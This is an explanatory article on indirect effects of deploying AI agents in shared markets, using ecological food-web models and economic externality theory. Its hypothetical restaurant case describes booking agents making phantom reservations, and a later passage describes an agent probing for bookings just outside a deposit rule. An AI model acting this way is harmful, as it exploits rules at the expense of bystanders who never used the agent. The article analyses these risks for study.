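# Indirect and unanticipated effects of deploying capable AI agents in shared environments

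## What an indirect effect of an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes sequences of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step human direction. It might book a table, buy a coat, trade shares or file a claim. Agents often work in a shared environment, meaning a market, network, website or other setting where an agent's actions change conditions for other actors. An indirect effect, which many writers call a "second-order effect", reaches one party through a change in another party's numbers or behaviour. For example, an agent can affect actors who never deal with it because someone who did now behaves differently or has gone out of business. Ecologists traced such effects through food webs, and economists through markets, long before AI agents existed.

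Software engineers use the word "agent" more loosely. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies it to any active software component that fulfils a function, including a program that controls a heating system. A thermostat can also have indirect effects, but it cannot change its tactics when the people around it change their behaviour.

### The restaurant case

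Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems calculate when to release tables. They learn to make phantom bookings, which hold tables that nobody will use, because this raises the number of confirmed seats for their own users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms treat the bookings as real demand and adjust prices. Although each system does exactly what its objective requires, the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants, surge prices for tables that were never available, and hundreds of people who cannot dine.

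Restaurants overbook to fill their tables, but overbooking can still leave tables empty because the number of phantom bookings differs from the average on most nights. Suppose a restaurant has 40 tables, and its program accepts 55 bookings because on average about 15 of every 55 are phantoms. If the agents place 25 phantom bookings one night, 30 parties arrive and 10 tables stand empty, although the website has shown no availability since noon. If the agents place only 5, 50 parties arrive and the restaurant turns 10 of them away.

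The direct effect of an agent is what it does to the parties it deals with. In this example, the booking system gives its user a seat and leaves the restaurant holding a table that no one will use. The restaurant's overbooking is an adaptation, a change in what people, institutions or programs do in response to a deployed agent. When the restaurant then turns away a couple who booked by telephone, the couple suffers an indirect effect, even though they have never used a booking agent and may not know that one exists.

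Trivedi and colleagues put the distinction in the form of an equation. Let J be the agent's performance after release, let θ be a setting that governs its behaviour (say, how freely it makes phantom bookings) and let π_j be the behaviour of another actor j. Then, slightly simplified,

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \sum_j \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi_j}\cdot\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}$$

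The first term on the right is what the agent would gain if everyone else carried on as before. Each term in the sum multiplies how much actor j changes its behaviour by how much that change affects the agent's results. J measures the agent's own results here, but the same equation works for a bystander. If J is instead the telephone couple's chance of a meal, the sum gives the part of their loss that comes from the reactions of restaurants and pricing programs.

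The case is a thought experiment, so it shows how such a chain could occur but gives no evidence of how often one does. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no existing system is yet a full society of AI agents, which they say requires agents with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population in sustained interaction. But an indirect effect can occur with just one agent, one party that reacts to it, and one party that depends on the reaction.

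### Indirect, unanticipated and harmful

People often use "indirect", "unanticipated" and "unpredictable" interchangeably. "Indirect" describes how an effect comes about. An effect is unanticipated if those who deployed the agent did not expect it, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. For example, a restaurant manager who had dealt with no-shows for twenty years could have told the booking firms how restaurants would react.

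The French economist Frédéric Bastiat thought this kind of foresight was the only difference between good economists and bad ones, who look only at the visible effect. In a passage quoted by Econlib, an online economics library, he wrote that the good economist also weighs "those effects that must be foreseen".

Indirect effects can also be good. Suppose the booking agents cancelled every unwanted table the moment their users changed plans. No-shows would fall, restaurants would overbook less, and the couple who telephoned would be more likely to get their dinner. That effect is indirect and welcome, and a booking firm could promise it in advance. Direct harms can be unexpected, as when an agent books the wrong night for its own user. Sometimes a firm foresees an indirect harm and goes ahead anyway because the harm will fall on others, which economists study as an externality.

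Darius and colleagues point out that positive behaviour by the components of a system (here, the agents) need not add up to a positive effect on the whole, and that the same holds for negative behaviour. They focus mainly on emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its parts taken singly. The term is narrower than "indirect effect". Some indirect effects may be emergent in this sense, but the overbooking is not, because anyone who knows how restaurants treat no-shows can trace each step that leads to it.

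### Why purposive action has unanticipated consequences

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton identified five causes of unanticipated consequences in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), which Econlib describes as the first and most complete analysis of the subject.

The most obvious cause is ignorance. People can't foresee the result of an action because they lack the necessary knowledge, sometimes because nobody has it and sometimes because getting it would take too much time and effort. A booking firm, for example, cannot inspect its rivals' programs. Another cause is error, which in Merton's account often comes from habit. People assume that an action that worked before will work again, even though conditions have changed. The booking firm makes this mistake if it tests its agent on reservations from last year, when restaurants had no reason to overbook.

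Merton called another cause the "imperious immediacy of interest." Someone wants the first result so badly that he does not consider the later ones, even though the relevant knowledge may be readily available. A firm that must report more confirmed seats by the end of the quarter is in this position.

Merton's fourth cause is basic values. People sometimes act because their values require it, without considering the consequences, and the outcome may weaken those values. His example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift produced wealth that then eroded people's austerity.

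The last cause is the self-defeating prediction. People act on a public forecast, and their actions can make it false. Merton cited Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and the misery of workers would grow. The prediction helped to spur workers to organise, which slowed the developments Marx had foretold. Similarly, a widely read forecast that every restaurant will be full on Friday could leave some of them empty. Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for the general case they study, in which people change the outcome by acting on the prediction.

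Merton was writing about people, so his causes of unanticipated consequences apply most naturally to the people who build and deploy agents. The causes also call for different remedies. Better testing helps against ignorance and error, but it does little when a firm is driven by immediate interest, because the firm may already have the test results and disregard them. Merton also warned against assuming that an unforeseen consequence must be undesirable.

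### Three channels of adaptation

An indirect effect needs somebody in the middle who changes. Trivedi and colleagues sort these changes into three channels, according to who adapts.

Behavioural adaptation is change in what individual people do, learn or remain able to do. The paper's example, also hypothetical, is radiology after AI diagnosis has become standard. Junior radiologists learn from images that the AI system has annotated, so the system shapes which patterns they notice. Senior radiologists get less practice working without it and catch fewer of the errors it misses. When doctors confirm the system's suggestions and developers train it on those confirmations, they create a feedback loop. The effect on patients is indirect because it comes through changes in their doctors. The evidence offered for behavioural adaptation comes from simpler tools. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), for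 example, found that habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps than people who found their own way. Such studies cover only the tool's users, so effects on third parties have to be inferred.

Institutional adaptation happens when organisations rewrite their rules and procedures. For example, some car insurers set premiums from monitored mileage, speed, acceleration and braking, a practice that predates AI agents. Drivers may change how they drive because the monitoring affects their premiums, and insurers then have to set prices for drivers whose behaviour their own pricing has influenced. Institutions usually adapt more slowly than individuals or programs, as Trivedi and colleagues note, but their changes last longer.

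The overbooking program in the restaurant case belongs to the third channel, algorithmic adaptation, in which other software retrains or adjusts. This has happened for years in online advertising, where programs bid against one another for space, platforms change the auction rules in response, and the bidding programs adapt to the new rules. The channels overlap here, since changing the auction rules is an institutional response to an algorithmic one.

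### What agents add to ordinary software

A conventional booking website also has indirect effects, but five features of AI agents may make such effects larger, faster or harder to trace: capability, generality, speed, the number of copies and shared underlying models.

A booking website does what its user clicks, whereas the more capable agents in the restaurant case discovered phantom bookings through learning. Trivedi and colleagues argue that weak systems provoke small adaptations, while systems that exploit their surroundings more deeply give others a stronger reason to react and so cause sharper shifts. They also prove that if other actors' adaptations harm the agent and are large enough, the sum in the equation outweighs the first term, and changes that improve the agent's score on past data make it perform worse after release. They call this property self-undermining. However, the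 proof assumes that the adaptations are harmful. Restaurants might instead give capable agents honest, up-to-the-minute availability, which would make the sum positive. The argument gives good reason to expect bigger reactions to more capable agents, but much less reason to expect that those reactions will always be hostile.

Capable agents are usually also general. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect this to make networks denser, because a general agent can deal with many kinds of counterpart. For example, an agent that books restaurants can also book taxis and theatre tickets, so a disturbance in one of these trades can spread to the others.

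Speed matters because the parties to a chain do not all adapt at the same pace. An AI developer can change a system's policy within days, while an organisation might need months, and skills, laws and social norms take weeks to years. Programs can therefore react to one another many times before a person has understood the first reaction. Hammond and colleagues point to the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms, which were far simpler than today's agents, contributed to the fall but did not cause it.

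A developer pays once to train a model and can then run millions of copies of it, so a habit that would otherwise be too rare to provoke a response can change how a whole trade works. When one diner makes a false booking, the restaurant loses one table's business, and no restaurant would rewrite its reservation policy over that. But if every copy of a popular agent makes false bookings, the no-show rate rises enough to make a policy change worthwhile.

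When many agents share an underlying model, their decisions can also become correlated. Take 1,000 booking agents, each with a 10% chance of cancelling on a given evening. If they decide independently, a city's restaurants will see about 100 cancellations, and nearly always between 70 and 130. If all 1,000 run on one model and respond to the same signal in the same way, the average is still 100, but all of them cancel on about one evening in ten and none cancel on the rest. Restaurants can plan for about 100 cancellations every evening, but not for an occasional evening with 1,000. Real agents will fall between these two cases, because their users give them different instructions. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents if current trends continue, but note that new developers have begun to produce strong models more cheaply.

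Some experimental evidence suggests that the choice of model affects how a whole population of agents behaves. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), as described by Hammond and colleagues, had language models play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, with later agents able to inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated around 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 populations began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations often stayed below 60%. The game was small and developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages have little bearing on current products. Still, the result suggests that a single developer's training choices could determine how a large share of the agents in a market behave.

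### Risk factors in systems of many agents

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead groups of agents to miscoordinate, fight or collude. Three are most relevant to indirect effects. Network effects occur when a small change in some agents, or in the links between them, greatly alters the behaviour of the whole group. Selection pressures in training, purchase and use favour some kinds of agent over others, so one agent's success changes how its rivals develop. Destabilising dynamics arise when systems adapt to one another and set off feedback loops or unpredictable swings. The other four factors concern indirect effects only in part. Information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust mostly affect the parties dealing with each other, although third parties may be harmed when a deal fails. Emergent agency refers to goals or capabilities that a group of systems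 has but its individual members lack. Multi-agent security covers new kinds of attack, some of which spread from one compromised agent to the next.

Hammond and colleagues tested one of the network effects, the build-up of errors as information passes from program to program, on 100 BuzzFeed news articles. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote the articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone, and answered the questions after each rewrite. It got about 96% right at the start and under 60% by the eighth version. A reader of that version is misinformed by a chain of programs but sees only the last one's output. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a humorous rewrite may omit facts as well as distort them, so the rate of decline is weak evidence about current systems. The experiment does show that errors can accumulate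 even when no program in the chain has been told to mislead.

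## Ecological models of indirect effects

Ecologists study indirect effects in food webs, the networks of species that eat one another. When spiders move into a meadow, the grass may grow better because the insects that eat it have become scarcer or more cautious. Ecologists can tell these two explanations apart with field experiments, and they can use a short formula to predict the levels at which a community's populations will settle after a lasting change to one of them. The evidence concerns animals and plants, so any comparison with AI agents is an analogy.

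### Two routes through a food web

An interaction chain is an indirect effect in which one species affects another by changing the numbers of a third. For example, spiders eat grasshoppers, so fewer remain to eat the grass, and the grass grows. Ecologists call this effect "density-mediated" because it depends on how many grasshoppers there are per square metre. Some ecologists, following Strauss (1991), define an indirect interaction as a one-way chain of direct interactions, which fits this case well.

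In an interaction modification, one species affects another by changing the behaviour of a third. The number of grasshoppers can stay the same, but each one eats less grass when spiders are nearby. Wootton distinguished this effect from the interaction chain in papers published in 1993 and 1994. Ecologists also call it "trait-mediated", because the animals in the middle sometimes change their bodies instead of their behaviour. Water fleas, for example, grow defensive spines when they detect chemicals from fish.

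The distinction matters for prediction. Werner and Peacor (2003) explain in *A Review of Trait-Mediated Indirect Interactions in Ecological Communities* that the basic models of ecology treat the strength of an interaction as a fixed property of two species. Under this assumption, an ecologist could measure how fast spiders eat grasshoppers and how fast grasshoppers eat grass, then combine the rates to describe the meadow. This works for interaction chains, but it fails if grasshoppers eat differently when spiders are around, because the rate at which they eat grass in a cage without spiders would then be wrong for a meadow with spiders.

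Both routes have counterparts in the restaurant case. If phantom bookings drive some restaurants out of business, their baker sells less bread, which is like an interaction chain. If every restaurant stays open but starts to require a credit card deposit, a couple without a card can no longer book a table, which is like an interaction modification. A count of the city's restaurants would show why the baker lost sales, but not why the couple can't book.

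### Trophic cascades and apparent competition

A trophic cascade occurs when a predator's effect on its prey carries on down the food chain to whatever the prey eats, as with the spiders, grasshoppers and grass. The predator can cause a cascade by changing the prey's numbers, behaviour or both. By analogy, suppose a ticket company deploys an AI agent to detect touts, who buy tickets in bulk to resell at a higher price. Some touts lose their accounts, and others buy less because they fear losing theirs. Both effects leave more tickets for fans who have never dealt with the agent.

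In apparent competition, which Holt described in 1977, two prey species harm each other through a predator they share. They may eat different food and live in different places. When one becomes more plentiful, the predators have more to eat and multiply. The larger predator population then eats more of the other species and can wipe it out. Someone who counted only the prey would see one species rise as the other fell, and might wrongly conclude that they were competing for food.

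Something similar could happen to companies that have no customers in common. Suppose a firm runs AI agents that claim refunds on behalf of passengers and keeps a share of the money. A large airline pays every claim without checking it, which earns the firm enough to run many more agents. The firm then uses them to file claims with a small coach company too. The coach company's costs rise because of the airline's refund policy.

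### Spiders that cannot bite

Schmitz, Beckerman and O'Brien (1997), in *Behaviorally Mediated Trophic Cascades*, separated the effects of fear from those of killing by gluing spiders' mouthparts together with surgical cement, so that the spiders could frighten their prey but not eat it. They worked in abandoned farm fields in Connecticut, using nursery web spiders and young grasshoppers of the most common local species.

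The glue could have spoiled the experiment by making the spiders sluggish or making them look harmless, so the researchers tested for both effects. Glued spiders were about as active as unglued ones. Grasshoppers moved differently when a real spider was present than when they were alone, and they responded differently to a toy spider than to a real one, but they showed no sign of telling glued and unglued spiders apart.

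The main experiment used mesh cages, each covering a tenth of a square metre of ground. Some cages contained only plants, and others contained plants and ten grasshoppers. The rest contained plants, ten grasshoppers and one spider, either glued or unglued. The experiment ran for 30 days each year, with 8 cages for each of the four arrangements in 1994 and 10 in 1995. The researchers counted the grasshoppers every two days, and at the end they cut, dried and weighed all the plants.

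Spiders that could not bite reduced the number of grasshoppers by 20% through fear alone, compared with cages without spiders. Spiders that could bite reduced it by 29%, but the difference between the two kinds of spider could be due to chance. Grasshoppers thinned out the grass in the cages without spiders and damaged it less in cages with either kind.

Changes in the grasshoppers' feeding may explain why spiders that could not bite still reduced grasshopper numbers. Frightened grasshoppers fed mostly between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., when the spiders are least active. In related observations, grass made up 91% of the grasshoppers' diet without spiders and 32.5% with them. Schmitz and colleagues estimate that these changes cut the grasshoppers' energy intake by about a quarter, so more of them would starve. Many of the grasshoppers killed by spiders that could bite would therefore probably have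 died anyway.

The statistical evidence that fear alone has an effect is not quite conclusive. If glued spiders had no effect, the chance of seeing differences at least this large would be 7% for grasshopper numbers and 8% for grass, both slightly above the usual 5% threshold. Schmitz and colleagues point out that the results with glued spiders were much closer to those with biting spiders than to those with no spiders. They also caution against extending the findings to adult grasshoppers, which are too big for these spiders to subdue.

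Werner and Peacor describe a similar result with different animals. Wissinger and McGrady (1993) studied dragonfly larvae that hunt the larvae of another dragonfly species, which in turn eat damselflies. When they removed part of the hunters' mouthparts so that the hunters could not eat their prey, the threat alone made the hunted larvae eat 61% fewer damselflies. Intact hunters reduced the number of hunted larvae by only 25%, so the change in behaviour protected the damselflies more than the change in numbers did.

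Fear can also move damage from one place to another. When Turner and colleagues (2000) put caged fish into tanks of snails, the snails spent more time under cover. Algae under cover fell to 8% of their level in tanks without fish, while algae near the surface increased 1.6-fold. A researcher who sampled only the surface would have concluded that fish are good for algae. The ticket company could make the same mistake if its agent scared touts from big stadiums into small clubs and the company checked only the stadiums.

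### Fear and killing across many experiments

*Scared to Death?* (Preisser, Bolnick and Benard, 2005) combined 166 studies from 49 publications to compare the effects of fear and killing. For each study, it divided each of these effects by the predator's total effect. In the Connecticut grasshoppers, for example, fear accounted for a 20% fall and the total fall was 29%, a ratio of about 69%. Across all the studies, the average ratio was 63% for fear and 51% for killing.

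The two ratios can add up to more than 100% because fear and killing sometimes have opposite effects. For example, if fear raises some measure of the prey by 0.5 and killing lowers it by 1, the measure falls by 0.5 in total. The effect of fear is then 100% of the size of the total effect, and the effect of killing is 200%.

The gap between the effects of fear and killing widened further down the food chain. The ratios were 58% for fear and 54% for killing when measuring effects on the prey, but 85% and 33% when measuring effects on what the prey eat. One reason may be that a spider eats one grasshopper at a time but can frighten every grasshopper nearby. Fear also protects plants even when no prey die, because prey that spend the day hiding eat less.

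However, the figures for the prey's food come from only 30 measurements in 14 papers, and Preisser and colleagues urge caution about them. The comparison also depends on the statistic. When they divided each effect by the variation in its experiment, killing had a bigger effect than fear on the prey (2.00 against 1.27), but fear still had the bigger effect on the prey's food (1.24 against 0.54). The results also differed by habitat. The ratios for effects on the prey's food were 93% for fear and 31% for killing in fresh water, but 57% and 53% on land.

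These percentages do not apply to firms or programs, but they can help researchers choose what to measure. A study that counted only the restaurants or touts that went out of business after an agent's release would miss the effects of changes the survivors made. In food webs, such changes are often at least as important as losses in number.

### Wolves, elk and trees in Yellowstone

Indirect effects are much harder to measure in a national park than in a cage. Wildlife managers reintroduced grey wolves to Yellowstone in 1995 and 1996, and many people now regard this as the classic example of a trophic cascade. According to the popular account, wolves reduced elk damage to young willows and aspens, and the trees recovered. Ecologists disagree about how large this effect was, even when they use the same data.

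According to SciTechDaily's *Did Wolves Really Transform Yellowstone?*, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) found only weak cascade effects in two decades of field experiments on the park's willows. William Ripple and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction* (2025). They reported that the average crown volume of willows, the space filled by their branches and leaves, rose by about 1,500% between 2001 and 2020. The data came from 25 streamside sites, according to the Conservation Biology Institute's *Wolves transform Yellowstone's landscape*, which attributes the growth to the effect of wolves and other large predators on elk "and other factors".

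In October 2025 the ecologist Daniel MacNulty and three colleagues published a rebuttal, *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*. They objected mainly that Ripple's team had calculated the willows' crown volume from their height, so the volumes were not independent evidence of growth. Such a calculation can also make a change look much bigger. If it assumes that volume rises with the cube of height, a willow that grows to 2.5 times its original height appears to have almost 16 times the volume, an increase of nearly 1,500%, even if nobody has measured its width. The critics also objected that the analysis compared plots that did not match.

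Ripple defended the measure in IFLScience's *Yellowstone's Wolves and the Controversy Racking Ecologists Right Now*. He said that crown volume captures a plant's size and growth in three dimensions, and that willows have grown strongly across much of the park's northern range since the wolves returned. That may be true, but it does not address the objection that the volumes were derived from heights, or show how much of the growth was due to wolves.

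There is a similar dispute about aspens. A study reported by The Wildlife Society, a professional body, concluded that ecologists had overestimated how much aspen regrowth wolves caused, because earlier researchers had not sampled the trees at random. According to ScienceAlert, Painter and colleagues (2025) then claimed a strong cascade, citing a 152-fold increase in the density of aspen saplings. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues replied in *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone* that flaws in the methods and interpretation had led Painter's team to exaggerate the effect.

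MacNulty told SciTechDaily that predators' effects on Yellowstone's plants are real but depend on context. The weak effect on willows found by Hobbs and colleagues seems better supported than the 1,500% figure, because it comes from field experiments rather than a modelled volume. Anyone who compares a market before and after the release of an AI agent will face similar problems. Other things change over the same years, the places that are easiest to measure may be unusual, and a measure calculated from a single number can make a modest change look dramatic.

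### Calculating the final change

A press perturbation is a lasting change applied to one member of a system, such as a farmer releasing a batch of spiders into a field every week. The spiders eat grasshoppers, the grass recovers, the remaining grasshoppers have more to eat, and so on until all the populations settle at new levels. Ecologists can calculate those levels without following every step.

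Let X be the list of the members' numbers, and let F(X) be the list of their growth rates. In a steady state X\*, nothing is growing or shrinking, so F(X\*) = 0. Now add a constant push K to the growth rates. If the numbers settle again after changing by x, the growth rates and the push must cancel out:

$$F(X^*+x)+K=0$$

If x is small, F(X\* + x) is approximately F(X\*) + Jx. J is a table of numbers called the Jacobian matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j shows how much member i's growth rate changes when there is one more unit of member j. Because F(X\*) is zero, this leaves

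$$Jx+K=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=-J^{-1}K$$

K contains the direct effects of the push, J contains the members' effects on one another, and x is the final change after all reactions. The steady state must also be stable, meaning that the system returns to it after a small disturbance. If it is unstable, the formula still gives an answer, but the system never settles there.

Take a chain with a resource, a consumer that eats it and a predator that eats the consumer, in that order:

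$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-0.5&-c\\0.5&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The middle row shows that the consumer grows faster when there is more of the resource, and more slowly when there are more consumers or predators. K adds one unit to the predator's growth rate and nothing to the others. The number c represents an interaction modification. The predator never eats the resource, but if c is positive, each consumer uses up more of the resource when the predator is present.

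Write x, y and z for the final changes in the resource, the consumer and the predator. The bottom row gives 0.5y − 0.5z + 1 = 0, so z = y + 2. The middle row gives x = y + z, which is 2y + 2. Substituting both into the top row, −x − 0.5y − cz = 0, gives

$$x=\frac{1-2c}{2.5+c},\qquad y=-\frac{2+2c}{2.5+c},\qquad z=\frac{3}{2.5+c}$$

| c | Resource | Consumer | Predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1.00 | −0.50 | +1.50 |
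| 0 | +0.40 | −0.80 | +1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.18 | −1.09 | +0.91 |

With c = 0, behaviour does not change and the result is an ordinary trophic cascade, in which predators increase, consumers decline and the resource recovers. The predator gains 1.2 units. It would have gained 2 if the number of consumers had stayed the same, but it reduces its own food supply by eating them. Trivedi and colleagues' equation splits an agent's results in the same way.

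As c rises, the benefit to the resource shrinks. It disappears at c = 0.5, where the harm from each consumer's greater appetite cancels the benefit of having fewer consumers. At c = 0.8 the resource is about 0.18 units worse off, even though the number of consumers has fallen further. Someone who watched only the consumers would expect the resource to have benefited. When c is negative, frightened consumers leave the resource alone, as the Connecticut grasshoppers did with grass, and the resource gains more.

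In the ticket example, the resource is the stock of tickets at the original price, the consumers are the touts and the predator is the detection agent. A positive c would mean that touts who expect to lose their accounts buy as many tickets as they can first. If they bought enough, fans would find fewer tickets on sale even though there were fewer touts. The example is simplified, because touts who bought more tickets would presumably earn more, which would change the middle row.

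The inverse matrix accounts for paths of every length, including those that loop back. Ecologists use a related calculation to trace energy through ecosystems, adding up direct flows, flows that take two steps, flows that take three and so on. Salas and Borrett (2010), in *Evidence for the Dominance of Indirect Effects in 50 Trophically-Based Ecosystem Networks*, found that indirect flows were larger than direct ones in 37 of 50 ecosystem models. This was true of 31 of the 35 models that included recycling and the microbes responsible for much of it. A large flow of energy does not necessarily have a large effect on a species' numbers, but these results show how much an analysis can miss if it stops after one step.

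### Four virtual invaders on Flat Holm

*Impact of cyber-invasive species on a large ecological network* (Doizy, Barter and colleagues, 2018) applied the formula to Flat Holm, a 35-hectare island in the Bristol Channel. Its food web contains 227 species: 133 invertebrates, 68 plants, 23 birds, 2 reptiles and a fungus. The researchers calculated the effects of introducing each of four virtual invaders. These were an invertebrate-eater like a hedgehog, a plant-eater like a goat or a rabbit, a carnivore like a cat, and an omnivore like a rat.

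With 227 species, J has 51,529 entries, far too many to measure individually. The researchers instead generated a million possible versions of the community by drawing uncertain quantities at random from biologically plausible ranges. One such quantity was how sharply a predator's intake rises when there is more prey. They discarded every version that would not return to its steady state after a small disturbance, then used the formula to calculate each invader's impact on the remaining versions, which numbered about 9,000.

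They also built a much simpler model with only five groups, such as one for all the birds and one for all the plants. The two models produced mostly the same broad pattern but differed on the carnivore's effects. In the five-group model, the carnivore benefited plants slightly, while in the full model it greatly benefited a few plants and moderately harmed most of them. The carnivore eats reptiles, but they also find more prey after it arrives. Its net effect on them was small in both models, but positive in the five-group model and negative in the full one.

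The result for plants shows that averages can mislead. An analyst who treated all of a city's restaurants as one group might find that booking agents helped them slightly, when a few restaurants were doing very well and most were losing money.

The rat had the most widespread effects. It reduced most of the bird species it ate, while birds outside its diet benefited. With fewer birds and reptiles to eat them, almost all the plant-eating species increased, and the plants suffered. Birds make up only about a tenth of the species on Flat Holm, but they played a major part in passing on the effects, especially the birds with varied diets. This may be partly because ecologists know more about what birds eat than what insects eat, so the food web contains more links for birds.

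Because of gaps in the data, the plant-eating invader also appeared to help some invertebrates, a result that Doizy and colleagues did not believe. They found that the data left out the plants these species eat, so in the model the invader reduced the number of their predators but could not affect their food supply. An analysis of AI agents could have the same flaw if it left out a supplier that some firms depend on, because those firms would look safer than they were.

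Nobody has tested the predictions by releasing these animals on Flat Holm. Doizy and colleagues compared the predictions with the effects of invaders elsewhere, including the brown tree snake on Guam, where ten of the twelve species of forest bird disappeared. But their method calculates the effects of a very small number of invaders and cannot predict an extinction, so the comparison supports the direction of the predictions more than their size.

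### Where the analogy with AI agents fails

The formula holds only for small changes near a steady state, and an interaction modification can make larger changes behave very differently. Vandermeer (2018), in *Some Elementary Mechanisms for Critical Transitions and Hysteresis*, studied a model in which a predator eats its prey but also helps the prey population to grow. Some ants, for example, protect the sap-sucking insects they eat from more dangerous enemies. Suppose the ants need more of these insects than can survive without protection. A small colony will starve, but a large one can protect enough insects to feed itself. If conditions slowly get worse, the large colony can survive for a while and then collapse suddenly, and a slight improvement afterwards will not bring it back. A calculation based on small changes around the healthy state cannot show that the collapsed state exists.

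The arrival of an AI agent may be a large change. Spiders have to breed, so the pressure they put on grasshoppers usually builds gradually. A developer can release an agent to millions of users in a day, which would make K large from the start. The developer can also update every copy at once, and J changes if the update alters how the agents treat other people and programs. If updates come faster than restaurants can adjust, the system may never reach the state the formula predicts.

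A grasshopper reacts to a spider it can detect, but AI agents and the people around them can also reason about rules and anticipate each other's behavior. A restaurant owner who reads about phantom bookings can demand deposits before any agent calls. An agent can then read the deposit policy and look for a booking that falls just outside it.

The links in the Flat Holm model also differ from those in commerce. Each one represents one species eating another, so one gains and the other loses. Doizy and colleagues left out pollination and seed dispersal, which benefit both species, and said that these could have a significant effect. Mutually beneficial exchanges are the norm in commerce. A restaurant and an honest booking agent both gain from a genuine reservation, so a model that treated them as predator and prey would give one of the effects the wrong sign.

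People can also change the rules of a market to alter how agents behave, whereas a conservationist can remove rats from an island but cannot get them to stop eating birds. For example, a booking platform could charge a small fee for every reservation and refund it when the diners arrive. Phantom bookings would then cost money, so the agents would have a reason to stop making them.

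## Economic models of indirect effects

Economists study many of the same chains of effects as ecologists, but in a market, price changes often transmit the effects. A price change makes some people poorer and others richer, so economists also ask whether people are worse off overall. Most of their models predate AI agents by decades. Economists who apply these models to agents rely mainly on theory and simulation, because few records of agents' transactions are public.

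### Effects that act directly and effects that act through prices

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. *Two Concepts of External Economies* (Scitovsky, 1954) distinguished two kinds, which economists now call technological and pecuniary. A technological externality, which need not involve computers, directly affects what someone enjoys or can produce, as when factory smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. A pecuniary externality acts only through prices, as when the factory's workers move into town and rents go up.

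AI agents can cause both technological and pecuniary externalities. Suppose thousands of shopping agents check a small shop's website every minute. If this slows the site for other customers, the agents impose a technological externality on them. If the agents buy so much stock that the shop raises its prices, the other customers suffer a pecuniary externality.

Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities* traces the distinction between true externalities and price effects to a long dispute about the English economist Arthur Pigou. In 1920 Pigou described activities that help people who don't pay for the benefit or harm people who aren't compensated, such as running a smoky factory or driving cars that wear down roads. He argued that markets could not maximise welfare in such cases. But he also included cases in which an industry's growth raises costs for the firms in it. His critics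 replied that if growth pushes up the price of land, the extra cost to firms is extra income for landowners, and society uses no additional resources. This argument persuaded most economists to stop treating price effects as true externalities.

Lagueux regards "externality" as a residual term for whatever the market leaves out. An effect can therefore stop being an externality when someone puts a price on it. For example, the internet company Cloudflare introduced "pay-per-crawl", which lets website owners charge agents for reading their pages. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) describes this as an application of Pigou's reasoning, because the agents' owners start to pay for the load their agents impose.

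### When price effects cancel out

Suppose AI travel agents send more visitors to a seaside town, and the price of a hotel room rises from £100 to £101. The town's regular visitors used to book 1,000 nights a month and now book 990. They pay £990 more for those nights, which the hotels gain. The other ten nights were worth between £100 and £101 each to the visitors who gave them up, so those visitors lose only about 50p a night on average, or £5 in total, and the rooms go to people who value them more.

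The £5 loss matters even less when the price change is smaller. If the price had risen by only 50p and the regular visitors had given up five nights, they would have paid the hotels about £500 more, half as much as before. They would have lost about £1.25 on the nights they gave up, a quarter as much. For small enough changes, economists can ignore this loss and treat the whole effect as a transfer of money.

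*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) sets out the conditions for this result. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given and do the best they can for themselves, prices must reflect the true cost of what people buy, and supply must equal demand. The paper then shows that price effects can reduce total welfare when people lack information or some markets are missing, which Greenwald and Stiglitz say is true of practically all economies. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) had already made the point about one kind of missing market, the one for contracts that pay out only if a particular event occurs.

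Second-hand laptops show how missing information causes the problem. Suppose 100 people own the same model, and 30 of the laptops have faults that only their owners know about. A good laptop is worth £300 to its owner and £400 to a buyer, while a faulty one is worth £100 to its owner and £150 to a buyer. If all 100 are for sale, the average laptop is worth £325 to a buyer, so they can all sell for £310.

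If shopping agents bargain the price down to £290, the owners of the good laptops would rather keep them, so only faulty ones remain on sale and the price falls to £150 or less. Seventy sales that would each have created £100 of value no longer happen, and nobody else gains the £7,000 that is lost. The agents changed only the price, but the lower price reduced the average quality of the laptops on sale, which matters to every buyer.

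If the price stayed at £290, a government could bring the good laptops back by paying each seller a £15 subsidy, without needing to know which laptops were faulty. The subsidy would transfer £1,500 from taxpayers to sellers and restore the £7,000. Agents might also solve the problem themselves if they could check each laptop's repair history, because buyers would then pay more for the good ones.

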